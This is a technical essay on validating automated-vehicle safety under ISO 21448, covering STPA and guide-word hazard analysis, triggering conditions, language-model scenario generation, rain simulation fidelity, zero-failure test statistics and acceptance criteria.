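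Guide words make it hard to overlook a simple deviation, but they don't identify its causes. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) notes that there is no systematic way to adapt the words to a new field, so the result depends on the expertise of whoever chooses them. The number of deviations also grows quickly if the team goes into too much detail.

### Unsafe commands and their causes

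System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method developed by Nancy Leveson at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts list the losses and hazards they want to prevent, then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. Next, they look for commands that would be unsafe in some context. Finally, they look for reasons a controller might issue those commands.

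*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes such a diagram for a forward collision avoidance system. A collision controller receives data about objects ahead from radar and camera, and data about the car from sensors on the pedals, steering and wheels. It warns the driver if it calculates a risk of collision. If the driver does not respond, the system brakes.

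An expert analysis of AEB, which Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, use as a baseline, lists four unsafe versions of the brake command:

- The controller gives no brake command when one is needed.
- It gives a brake command when there is no risk of collision.
- It gives the command too late.
- It applies the brakes for too long or too short a time.

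STPA's categories of unsafe commands resemble the guide words, but analysts using STPA also ask what false assumption about the world would lead the controller to give the wrong command. Suppose the designers let a driver override AEB by pressing the accelerator. If a startled driver presses the accelerator instead of the brake, the controller treats this as a deliberate override and doesn't brake. The radar, camera, pedal sensor and brakes all work, and the software follows its rule. A team using guide words could think of this case too, but the STPA diagram leads them to it because it shows the pedal sensor as an input to the braking decision.

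*Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, by Graubohm and colleagues at the Technical University of Braunschweig, examines the hazard of a level 4 car coming too close to a pedestrian. They identified two behaviours that could lead to it: failing to stop for someone in the lane, and steering out of the lane towards someone nearby.

From these they derived 14 unsafe commands. They set aside two that involved human error in remote driving, and the other 12 led to 103 scenarios. Of these, 48 had causes unrelated to SOTIF, often a broken control unit or a network fault. They linked the remaining 55 scenarios to 18 triggering conditions, such as low sun, rain and a dirty vehicle. Some conditions were linked to more than 40 scenarios, and some scenarios had up to 14 possible conditions.

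These links show which conditions deserve attention first. But the 18 conditions were a selection. Graubohm and colleagues used four conditions for rain and dirt, whereas ISO's annex distinguishes rain, sleet, hail, fog, falling snow, lying snow and more. They used STPA to find where a condition could affect the car, but drew the conditions themselves from what they already knew about weather and roads.

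### What each method misses

Analysts need a list of hazards before they can start STPA. Graubohm and colleagues criticise several publications for implying that the method finds them. They also warn that if analysts overlook a hazardous behaviour, they will also miss every unsafe command and scenario that follows from it. For example, the expert analysis of AEB lists insufficient braking as a hazard, but none of its four unsafe commands clearly covers braking that is too weak. An analyst using the guide word "less" would have found this command quickly.

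Guide words tend to miss hazards that arise from interactions between parts that each work properly. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) found that STPA could identify such hazards in an ISO 26262 analysis. It seems best to use guide words to list the ways the car could misbehave and STPA to trace the causes. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2021) applies the four methods to AEB and also discusses combining methods.

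The practical advantage of STPA over older methods is less certain. Sulaman and colleagues applied STPA and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which examines how each component could fail, to the same collision avoidance system and got similar results. However, the researchers treated object detection as a single simple block, so the comparison is weak evidence about systems that misread complex scenes. Waymo uses both methods, along with fault trees and its own hazard analysis for driving software, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020).

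ISO also recommends simpler sources of ideas. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* lists several that suit planning software, including requirements, boundary values, triggering conditions common to many systems, and field experience.

### From lists of factors to scenarios

Once engineers have a list of factors, such as light, weather, road surface and type of object, they combine values of these factors into scenarios. Ten factors with four values each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Simulating them one after another, at one minute each, would take about two years, and adding an eleventh factor with four values would increase that to about eight years.

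Engineers can first remove impossible combinations, such as low sun at midnight. They can then use pairwise selection to choose a smaller set of tests in which every pair of values occurs together at least once. Each test of ten factors covers 45 pairs, so a few dozen tests are enough. Engineers use this method on the assumption that many failures need only one or two conditions.

A smaller example shows what this leaves out. Three factors with two values each give eight combinations, and four tests cover every pair:

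| Test | Light | Road | Object ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overcast | Dry | Car |
| 2 | Overcast | Wet | Pedestrian |
| 3 | Low sun | Dry | Pedestrian |
| 4 | Low sun | Wet | Car |

None of the four tests has a pedestrian on a wet road in low sun. If the sun's reflection from the wet surface hides people but not cars, the car passes all four tests despite this dangerous weakness. Testing every combination of three values would reveal it, but for ten factors with four values each, that takes at least 64 tests, and testing every combination of four values takes at least 256. Engineers can also add combinations they suspect on physical grounds, which here would take one extra test.

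Pairwise selection is one of several ways to sample. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) mentions methods that sample parameter values or interactions between features. All of them sample from a list that someone has already written.

### Finding conditions in data

Recorded data can point to a factor missing from ISO's list. Adee and Gansch (2023), researchers at the car-parts maker Bosch, note in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* that the list is not exhaustive and that the standard gives no concrete method for finding new factors. They propose using a Bayesian network, a diagram of conditions and outcomes in which each link carries probabilities, such as the probability that the software misses an object in rain at night.

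A statistical test picks out scenes that the network explains badly. Experts study these scenes and suggest which condition the network lacks. The researchers add it and run the test again.

Suppose the network predicts that the software misses 2% of vehicles on a dry road in daylight. In 200 separate encounters at tunnel exits, the expected number of misses is 4, but the recordings contain 12. If the 2% rate were correct, 12 or more misses would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such samples. The experts look at the images and notice that the camera is still set for the dark tunnel, so they add "sudden change in brightness" to the network.

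This is a better way to find new conditions than brainstorming, because engineers start with surprising data and then look for an explanation. Someone still has to recognise the cause in the image. A team that tests 10,000 groups of scenes should expect up to 10 false alarms at this threshold. The method works only on recorded scenes in which someone has established what was really there, because otherwise a missed pedestrian doesn't appear in the data.

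Crash reports and fleet recordings can also narrow the search to combinations that actually occur. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, describe one system that builds scenarios from crash reports and road diagrams, and another that searches performance logs for failure patterns and retrieves similar scenarios from a database.

Crash reports are biased because most describe the mistakes of human drivers. People crash when they are tired or drunk, problems a computer doesn't have, and they rarely brake because they mistake a road sign for a truck, as an automated system might. Recordings from a fleet with the same sensors and software as the system being tested avoid this bias, but a small fleet may never encounter the rarest combinations of conditions.

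### Can language models propose the conditions?

Large language models are trained on far more accident reports and engineering papers than any safety team has read, so they could suggest conditions the team has overlooked. Qi and colleagues tested this in 2023 by using ChatGPT in an STPA of emergency braking. Its results were inadequate without human experts, but experts who exchanged frequently with the model could get better results than experts working alone. Prompts written specifically for STPA made the answers more relevant, though the model's results tended to be conservative and less comprehensive.

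Models have improved greatly since then. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy for a tool in which language models complete parts of an STPA, checked against existing analyses by engineers and researchers. This comparison is a fair test of whether a model can save time, but it doesn't test whether the model can find what the analysts missed.

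Recent models still have difficulty judging risk. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,000 cases from real ISO 26262 analyses, all about a car that accelerates when it shouldn't. The models listed the people at risk almost perfectly, but their descriptions of how the hazard arises in the given scenario scored at most 0.20 out of 1. The paper calls the models' hazard narratives plausible, which seems generous given these scores.

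The ratings were also poor. Wu and colleagues measured them with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. The best model scored 0.51 for severity, 0.22 for controllability and 0.26 for the resulting integrity level. When asked to reason step by step, the models more often made the dangerous error of labelling hazards QM that experts had placed at levels A to C. The share of hazards with this error rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. The cases concern faults, but ISO 21448 also uses severity and controllability to screen hazards, so engineers shouldn't leave that screening to a model.

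### An experiment with two models and a simulator

A simulator can check the scenarios a language model proposes. Hodge and colleagues built a loop in which one language model writes a scenario, a second criticises it, the first revises it and a simulator runs it. If the system under test performs badly, the first model writes similar scenarios. Otherwise, it writes one that differs from its recent attempts. They used two different models because a single model tended to approve its own work.

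The system under test was a simulated robot with a lidar, which had to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles. The language-model loop and two random generators each produced 512 scenarios, and the robot attempted every scenario 50 times. It succeeded in about 80% of attempts in the random scenarios, but it succeeded less often and had more collisions in the loop's scenarios. In the worst of these, obstacles crowded around its starting point, and it collided 89 times in 50 attempts.

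It is doubtful that this condition was new. The loop compares each scenario only with its own recent output, not with what engineers already know. The robot had trained with five movable obstacles, all of the smallest size, while the test allowed ten that could be three times as large. An engineer who knew this would probably have tried a crowded start early.

The language models also usually chose the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, whereas the random generators varied the numbers, so some of the extra failures may come just from fuller rooms. A random generator that always used 10 obstacles and 20 tiles would have been a fairer comparison.

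The scenarios were mostly valid, but some contained more than ten obstacles although the instructions forbade it. When Hodge and colleagues removed the description of the room from the instructions, the model also made obstacles too large. Unrealistic scenarios are harder to define for a public road. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes work that uses other language models to judge whether driving scenarios are realistic. This could remove impossible scenes, but a model might also reject a rare but possible scene because little in its training text resembles it.

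The relevance to cars is limited because nothing in the room moved except the robot. *Risk-Aware Driving Scenario Analysis with Large Language Models* (Gao, Piccinini and Betz, 2025) deals with road traffic. Its framework uses language models to identify which simulated scenarios are critical to safety, and makes harmless ones more dangerous to test motion-planning software. This can find weaknesses in planning, but a scenario that contains only the paths of vehicles can't show that low sun would hide a vehicle.

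For now, random and language-model searches work best together, as Hodge and colleagues recommend. Random generation covered the room more evenly, while the language models concentrated on difficult layouts.

### Why nobody can certify the list

Engineers can prove that a set of tests covers every pair of values on a list, but not that the list contains every factor that matters. Graubohm and colleagues leave open how to check the thoroughness of an STPA, and Hodge and colleagues have no absolute measure of coverage for their loop. Statistical methods can estimate the risk from undiscovered conditions, but they don't identify those conditions.

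Triggering conditions are hard to find partly because they are hard to describe in advance. Waymo's engineers could have listed tow trucks, pickups and vehicles facing backwards without listing a pickup towed backwards at an angle across two lanes. A language model might well have described that scene, but someone still had to know or test how Waymo's software predicted the motion of a towed vehicle to recognise the scene as a triggering condition.

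A software update can also make a list of triggering conditions incomplete, even if nothing on the road has changed, as happened with school buses after Waymo's August 2025 release. Developers therefore have to repeat at least part of the search after each major update, including for conditions that the previous version handled well.

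## How the response to known conditions is tested

Once engineers have identified a possible triggering condition, such as heavy rain, they need to test how the car responds to it. Clause 10 of ISO 21448 covers these known scenarios, with separate checks of the sensing, the planning algorithms, the actuation and the complete system. Under the 2019 edition (ISO, 2019), a response is acceptable if the probability of a hazardous event is below the validation target and no particular scenario makes a vehicle behave dangerously every time. ISO's example of such a scenario is a structure that always causes excessive emergency braking. It might barely affect the fleet average, but someone who passes it on the way to work would face the hazard every day.

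### Five ways to test in heavy rain

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a car will stop for a stationary vehicle in rain of 50 mm per hour. Five kinds of test can each supply part of the answer.

| Test | What engineers can vary | What stays fixed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | The software and its settings | The rain, the traffic and the recorded car's path | How the scene would change if the car reacted differently |
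| Simulation | Rain, light, speed and traffic | The models of the sensors and the weather | Any effect that nobody has modelled |
| Hardware in the loop | The same as in simulation | The car's real computer | Water on a real sensor |
| Test track | Rain setting, speed and obstacle | The site and its nozzles | Natural raindrops and spray from heavy traffic |
| Public road | Route and season | Very little | Repeatable conditions and most rare combinations |

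Engineers can test several software versions on the same recording of rain, so any difference in the results comes from the software. But the recording doesn't change in response to the software's decisions. If the recorded car began braking 60 metres from the obstacle and the new software would wait until 40 metres, the images after the 60-metre point come from a car that was already slowing down.

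The rain in a recording is also often poorly documented. Patel and Jung classed a scene in the nuScenes dataset as rainy if its description contained the word "rain", which doesn't give the rain rate or distinguish falling rain from a wet road. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses RainSense, a dataset with measured rain rates, but none of its 728 samples exceeds 20 mm per hour. Neither dataset is enough to settle the question about 50 mm per hour.

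In a simulation, engineers can run the same scene without rain, with 20 mm of rain per hour and with 50 mm, and change nothing else. The result covers only the effects in the model. If the model includes drops in the air but not drops on the sensor's window, the car may pass in simulation but fail in real rain.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the car's real computer to simulated sensor data in real time, which can reveal delays. For example, if false echoes from rain lengthen the processing time from 50 to 150 milliseconds, a car at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres further before it brakes. ASAM (2022), a standards body for vehicle development and testing, lists closed-loop hardware tests separately from data replay. In a closed loop, the computer's braking changes the simulated sensor data that follows, which doesn't happen in replay.

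A test track adds real water and sensors, and engineers can repeat a run as often as they like. Public roads add natural rain, spray and other drivers, but engineers can't control when it rains. They also need an independent record of what was on the road, or they won't notice an obstacle that the car failed to detect but didn't hit.

Regulators now expect a combination of these methods. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules require credible testing methods such as simulation, track and real-world testing, as S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports. Credibility matters because both simulated and artificial rain can differ a lot from real rain.

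### Artificial rain on a test track

Track operators usually describe their artificial rain by the equipment setting. Xia and colleagues cite measurements at two European facilities, where a setting of 50 mm per hour produced about 31 mm per hour at CARISSMA in Germany and 39 at PAVIN in France. A car could therefore pass a "50 mm" test at either site without being exposed to 50 mm of rain per hour.

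The rain also varies within a site. Xia and colleagues measured it at 45 points in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long, all at the same "drizzle" setting. Average rain rates along parallel paths ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 mm per hour, so moving the test car sideways by less than its own width could more than double the rain in front of its sensors.

Even at the correct rain rate, the drops may be wrong. Natural drops fall faster the larger they are, but the artificial rain contained many small, slow ones. For drops of a single size, the rate at which rain removes light from a lidar beam is approximately

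β = 3R / (D × v)

where R is the rain rate, D the diameter of the drops and v their falling speed. Slow drops stay in the air longer, and small drops block more light than large ones holding the same amount of water. With the fall speeds that *A Methodology to Model the Rain and Fog Effect* uses, rain of 50 mm per hour gives a β of about 0.0035 per metre if the drops are 2 mm across and 0.011 if they are 1 mm across. Halving the diameter therefore roughly triples the loss.

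Tests in artificial rain can produce misleading results. In one experiment that Xia and colleagues cite, a lidar recorded fewer points on its target as the rain grew heavier, then more again at 120 mm per hour. The researchers attributed the increase to a change of nozzles, which altered the drops and the spray pattern. Someone who looked only at the rain rate might have concluded that very heavy rain interferes less with lidar than moderately heavy rain does.

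Xia and colleagues propose rating each path through the artificial rain by the natural rain rate it best represents, the uncertainty of that rate, and how closely the sizes and speeds of the drops match those of natural rain. They increase the uncertainty if a lidar's measurements of a dummy in the artificial rain differ from those in real rain. The two paths they recommend represent 11.5 and 8.3 mm per hour, with realism scores of 0.43 and 0.46, where 1 is a perfect match.

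This is a clear improvement on quoting the equipment setting, but the method sets no threshold for realism. The natural rain used for comparison also did not exceed 20 mm per hour, so the comparison isn't yet evidence about tests in heavier rain.

### How accurate a simulated sensor has to be

A test can use a simulated sensor that differs from the real one if the difference is too small to change whether the sensor passes. Suppose a lidar must detect an obstacle at 50 metres, and earlier measurements show that the simulated range is within 10% of the real one. If the simulated range is 60 metres, the real range is at least about 54 metres and the lidar passes. If the simulated range is 52 metres, the real range could be below 50, and the developer needs a better model or a real test.

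The acceptable error therefore depends on what the test is for. *A Multi-Layered Approach for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Radar Perception* (Ngo, Bauer and Resch, 2021) makes the same point about radar. It compares simulated and real sensor data directly, then compares how well tracking software works with each. The second comparison is needed because a large error in the data may not affect the tracker, while a small one might make it lose a car.

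*A Methodology to Model the Rain and Fog Effect* measured such differences for a lidar. Its rain model creates drops one by one, calculates which of them each laser beam hits, and passes the weakened signal through a model of the sensor's electronics. The researchers compared the results with a real lidar in artificial rain of 16 to 98 mm per hour and in artificial fog. The rain signal figures in this table are for simulated drops of the same sizes as the real ones.

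| Quantity | Average error in rain | Average error in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Signal loss | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 4.3% | 15.7% |
| Share of points on the target that remain | 2.1% | 7.5% |
| Rate of false points | 14.7% | 48.2% |

This simulated lidar seems good enough to test whether a nearby obstacle remains visible in rain. It is much less suitable for estimating how often fog will make a car brake unnecessarily, because its rate of false points in fog was off by nearly half. This error may have occurred because the researchers did not measure the sizes of the real fog droplets.

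Errors that look moderate can matter a great deal at high speed. For example, the lidar from the British weather test detects a dark surface at 220 metres in clear air. In 50 mm of rain per hour with a textbook mix of drop sizes, β is about 0.0043 per metre, which reduces the range to about 127 metres. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² on the wet road can stop within that distance from 120 km/h.

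If the simulation makes the signal loss 16% too small, it gives a range of 135 metres, and a speed of 124 km/h appears safe. At that speed, the real car would hit the obstacle at about 32 km/h. If the loss is 32% too small, the average size of the error when the simulated drops followed the textbook distribution, 128 km/h appears safe and the impact speed is 47 km/h. Engineers can guard against this by making the simulated rain worse by at least the measured error. They would still be extrapolating, since the researchers compared rain only on targets up to about 20 metres away.

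*From Model-Based to Data-Driven Simulation* (2023), a survey, reports that researchers increasingly train sensor models on real recordings instead of relying only on physics. Models trained this way can reproduce effects that are hard to calculate. But a model trained on rain of up to 20 mm per hour has no data on heavier rain, for which simulation would be most useful.

Matching the positions of the cars in a real scene isn't enough to make a simulation equivalent to it. *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift* (2023) recorded real drives and recreated the same scenarios in simulation. Object detectors trained on the simulated version lost about 14% in average precision. The study concerns simulated data for training, so the figure can't be used directly as an error margin for testing.

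### How many trials without a failure are enough

A realistic test can still include too few trials. Suppose each trial is one encounter with a stationary vehicle in heavy rain, and the developer wants to show that the car's failure rate in such encounters is below α. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most (1 − α)ⁿ when p is α or higher.

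The developer accepts a small probability δ, often 5%, of passing a car that should have failed. The number of trials must therefore satisfy

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − α) ≤ ln δ. Since ln(1 − α) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

This is the zero-failure bound. At δ = 0.05 it is close to 3/α, so a limit ten times stricter needs about ten times as many trials. The last column shows how many trials a developer needs if the plan allows one failure.

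| Limit α | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with at most one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

The developer has to choose the plan before testing starts. A team that adds trials after each failure until the result looks good can easily exceed the 5% error probability.

The bound is also only a minimum. A car that fails in 0.5% of encounters has half the failure rate that a 1% limit allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. To expect to pass a test of this size, developers need a car with a failure rate many times lower than the limit, or a longer test that allows some failures. For very rare events such as fatal crashes, the required test distances become impractical.

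Independence is the hardest condition to meet. A developer can drive a car towards the same dummy in the same artificial rain 299 times in a few days, but this shows only how the car handles that dummy in that rain. If the car's sensors would miss a pedestrian in a dark coat, a thousand more runs with the same dummy won't reveal it.

### A threshold chosen in clear weather and used in rain

Developers often have test results for one condition and want to rely on them in another. Patel and Jung studied this problem with their lidar-based car detectors on the KITTI and nuScenes datasets. ISO 21448 lets developers derive performance targets for single elements from the acceptance criterion for the whole vehicle. Here the target is a limit on the share of wrong boxes among those the software passes to the planner, averaged over frames.

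The software can meet the target by rejecting any box whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Patel and Jung measured uncertainty in two ways with their groups of four networks. One measure rises when the networks' estimates of a box's position and size differ more, and the other rises when their confidence that a car is there is lower.

Each threshold was chosen using recordings from one condition, such as clear weather. Candidates were tested from strictest to loosest until the data no longer showed that the limit was met. The last candidate to pass meets the limit with at least 95% probability, but only on data distributed like the recordings used to choose it.

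They then used the same threshold in another condition, such as rain, and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong boxes there. With a limit of 10%, the three possible outcomes look like this (the intervals are invented):

| Outcome | Example interval | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | 4–8% | The data show that the target is met in rain |
| Not applicable | 12–20% | The data show that it is not met in rain |
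| Not determined | 7–13% | The data don't settle the question |

The third outcome makes the test more useful than a simple pass or fail, because a lack of evidence can't count as success. The researchers moved thresholds from near objects to distant ones, from clear weather to rain and from one dataset to the other, and also did the reverse of each. They fixed target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% before calculating any outcome, and added limits of 5% and 10% only to explore how the test behaves.

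When every frame was counted as an independent trial, some thresholds clearly failed. One, chosen in clear weather for the 10% limit, let through an average of 9% wrong boxes in clear weather and 17% in rain. Thresholds chosen at near distance also broke the 10% limit at far distance. Thresholds chosen for the 10% limit still met it when moved from rain to clear weather or from far to near distance.

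At the 1% limit, the clearest failure came from moving a threshold from nuScenes to KITTI. The two detectors' uncertainty values fell in different ranges, so a threshold that was strict for one was loose for the other. Moving thresholds between weather conditions did not demonstrably break the 1% limit in any case.

The failure in rain did not show up in a common quality measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). AUROC measures how well the uncertainty values separate correct boxes from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. It rose slightly, from 0.844 in clear weather to 0.856 in rain.

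The failure was possible because AUROC doesn't depend on what share of the boxes is wrong. Suppose a threshold accepts 80% of correct boxes and 10% of wrong ones in any weather. If 33 of 100 boxes are wrong, as in the clear scenes, it accepts 53.6 correct and 3.3 wrong boxes on average, so 5.8% of the accepted boxes are wrong. If 42 are wrong, as in the rainy scenes, that share rises to 8.3%. In the real data, the wrong boxes were also spread differently over the frames, which raised the average further.

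### Why rejecting most detections is no success

Software can meet any limit on the wrong bounding boxes it passes to the planner by rejecting every box, but the vehicle will then drive into stationary cars. Developers who meet a limit by making the software very strict cause a milder form of the same problem, because the software also rejects some correct boxes.

Patel and Jung count a frame with no accepted boxes as having no errors. If only 0.5% of frames contain an accepted box, the average share of wrong boxes can't exceed 0.5%, even if every accepted box is wrong. They therefore report how many correct boxes each threshold keeps. No transferred threshold that demonstrably met the 1% limit kept more than 29% of them, and one type of threshold moved from KITTI to nuScenes kept almost none.

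Before this step, the networks' combined detections matched only 40% of the labelled cars on nuScenes, although the labels include distant and hidden cars. If the software then keeps 29% of the correct boxes, only about 12% of the labelled cars reach the planner.

Missing a real car can be more dangerous than detecting one that isn't there, so Patel and Jung call for a second target, a minimum share of real cars that must reach the planner. Both targets should apply in the same conditions. Otherwise a supplier could reduce false braking in rain by discarding detections of real cars, and a rain test that measured only false braking would record this as an improvement.

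### Frames or whole recordings

The verdicts above depend on treating frames as independent, which they aren't. A nuScenes scene lasts about 20 seconds, with labelled frames half a second apart, so about 40 frames show much the same cars on the same wet road. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead of frames, only 5 of their 240 tests stayed conclusive, and all five were "applicable" results on nuScenes at the exploratory 10% limit.

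The zero-failure bound explains most of this collapse. At a limit of 1%, the researchers need at least 299 independent recordings to choose a threshold and 368 more to test it. The test needs more recordings because it uses a stricter error probability of 2.5%. The nuScenes validation set has 150 scenes, and KITTI's has 45 drives. Each half of the divided nuScenes data contains only 9 to 12 scenes with rain. Twelve scenes with no wrong boxes could support a limit no lower than about 22%.

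None of the outcomes was "not applicable" when whole recordings counted as trials, but there were too few recordings to show whether thresholds transfer safely. The failures found by counting frames are still useful warnings, because nearly all of them reappeared when the researchers kept each recording entirely in one part of the data while still counting its frames separately. But the error probabilities stated for these failures are unreliable, so they shouldn't appear as proof in a safety argument.

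The true amount of evidence probably lies between the two counts in many cases, because one scene can contain several quite different encounters. It can also be smaller than the number of scenes, because several nuScenes scenes may come from one drive on one rainy day. Until someone measures the dependence, counting whole recordings is safer.

The study also used only one type of detector and one class of object, and the researchers trained the nuScenes networks for only about half the usual time. The rain may not have caused the failure, since the rainy scenes differed from the clear ones in other ways. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about a production car, but the calculation of how many recordings a test needs applies to any detector.

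### What developers can do when a test fails

ISO 21448 groups the remedies under modifying the system, restricting the function and handing over authority, and it covers measures against misuse separately. Modifying the system can mean improving an element or adding another.

The simplest improvement to a lidar detector that fails in rain is a stricter threshold for rain. The car then needs a rain signal to determine when to apply it, and the developer has to include that signal's errors in the permitted error rate. A single threshold that works in every condition needs no rain signal, but it rejects more real cars in good weather. Better training or a different sensor position may avoid this trade-off, though both take longer.

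If no threshold keeps enough real cars, adding a different type of sensor is more promising. A radar may still detect a vehicle that the lidar has lost. The developer must test the two together in rain, because heavy rain can weaken the radar too. Changes to tracking, fusion or planning can also help, for example by removing false boxes that appear in only one frame.

Restricting the function works faster. In ISO's example, the afternoon sun blinds a camera and the system continues with less authority, using radar and other sensors. In rain, a car could limit its speed to suit its reduced lidar range, but only if a monitor recognises the rain in time.

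Handing control to the driver is the weakest remedy for a sudden downpour. ISO's example of a handover is a snowstorm that blinds every sensor, so the system asks the driver to take over. The driver must be able to manage the transition in the time available, and a driverless car doesn't have this option.

If the result is "not determined", developers first need more evidence. They can record more independent drives in rain and, in the meantime, treat the target as unverified in rain. They can calculate the minimum number of recordings before driving. At a limit of 1%, choosing and testing a threshold takes at least 667 separate rain recordings, none of them containing a wrong box.

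Every remedy changes the system, so earlier test results may no longer apply. In the 2019 edition, ISO asks developers to retest every release against any trigger that has caused potentially hazardous behaviour, and to retest other functions that depend on the changed part. If developers add a stricter threshold for rain, for instance, they would need to check that a wet road under a clear sky doesn't activate that threshold and make the car discard vehicles it used to detect.

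## How the risk from unknown scenarios is estimated

Developers cannot write tests for scenarios that nobody has thought of, so they estimate the total risk from these scenarios (area 3 in ISO's diagram) statistically, mostly from long drives and simulations. They first have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Choosing an acceptance criterion

Safety engineers usually start from one of these principles:

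- The new system must be no worse than a comparable one already in use.
- The risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), so the developer keeps reducing it until a further reduction would cost far more than it is worth.
- The system must cause less harm overall than human drivers do, which engineers call a positive risk balance.

The first principle depends heavily on the comparison group. A developer can compare a robotaxi with taxi drivers, all drivers, or drivers of new cars with emergency braking, and each group crashes at a different rate. ALARP gives no number, but it applies to individual hazards. Under ALARP, Waymo would have had to ask whether suspending service at school times was worth the cost, even if its cars already crashed less often than human drivers.

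A positive risk balance gives a number, but it can hide a shift of risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians over a certain distance, and automated cars would kill 30 occupants and 40 pedestrians over the same distance. Total deaths fall from 100 to 70, but pedestrian deaths double. It therefore seems best to treat a positive balance as a minimum and apply ALARP as well.

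The criterion also has to be defined for a specific kind of harm. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) puts the accident rate of an average German driver at about 10⁻⁵ per hour. At an average speed of 30 mph, US drivers have about 3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths and 2 × 10⁻⁵ reported injuries per hour, so a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour would be far too lax for deaths but fairly strict for injuries. Popov and colleagues also expect the real target to be outperforming good drivers, not average ones.

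In the European Union, the choice is part of vehicle approval. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the approval rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Guidance on the regulation from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, includes an appendix on safety targets and acceptance criteria.

### From false braking to a validation target

A validation target expresses the criterion as a quantity that a test can measure. An annex of ISO's 2019 edition covers one example, the acceptable rate of false alarms in automatic emergency braking. The calculation below applies the chain of probabilities from Putze and colleagues to invented numbers.

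Let the acceptance criterion be at most one injury from false braking per 100 million hours of driving. The developer estimates that another car is close behind 10% of the time, that its driver then fails to avoid a collision in 5% of cases, and that 10% of such collisions injure someone. The highest acceptable rate of false braking is

10⁻⁸ / (0.10 × 0.05 × 0.10) = 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

or once in 50,000 hours. By the zero-failure bound used for the rain tests, the developer needs about three times that, 150,000 hours without a single false braking, to show this with 95% confidence. Waiting for injuries instead would take 300 million hours. The chain makes the test 2,000 times shorter because false braking is much more common than the injuries it causes.

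The reduction in test hours is valid only if the three percentages are accurate. If the car brakes falsely mainly under motorway bridges, where another car follows closely 40% of the time, the target rises to 600,000 hours. A figure for average traffic would be wrong here, so developers have to measure the gaps between cars where the false braking happens. The calculation also leaves out people inside the braking car. The engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2023) lists hard braking as one way an automated vehicle can hurt its passengers.

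NHTSA identified no collision in roughly 25,900 incidents of needless braking in Teslas, which provides a rough check on the example's 0.5% probability of a collision. The same bound puts the probability for these incidents below about 0.012% each. But most of those cars only slowed down, and the bound assumes that the incidents were independent and that NHTSA would have learned of every collision.

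### Driving to safety

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the zero-failure bound to whole vehicles. They work at RAND, a US research organisation, and their benchmark was the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. For 95% confidence, the number of miles without a death must be at least

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to show that their rate of fatal crashes is no higher than that of human drivers. This is the easiest case, because it assumes the cars have no fatal crashes and only have to match human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to measure the rate to within 20%, and the distance needed to show that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers is safer.

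| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no event | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a fleet 20% better than people is better (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

They concluded that developers cannot show that a vehicle is safe before release just by driving it. That still holds for a new developer with a hundred cars, but Waymo's fleet has since become much larger. Waymo's published mileages by city add up to about 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. According to a Waymo blog post, the company drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it must have passed 275 million in early July.

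Even after that distance, the bound holds only if no crash in those miles killed anyone, and if the miles are independent and resemble future driving. The benchmark must also be suitable. The US average includes motorways, country roads and motorcycles, whose riders die about 20 times as often per mile, whereas robotaxis mostly drive in cities. The human death rate also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

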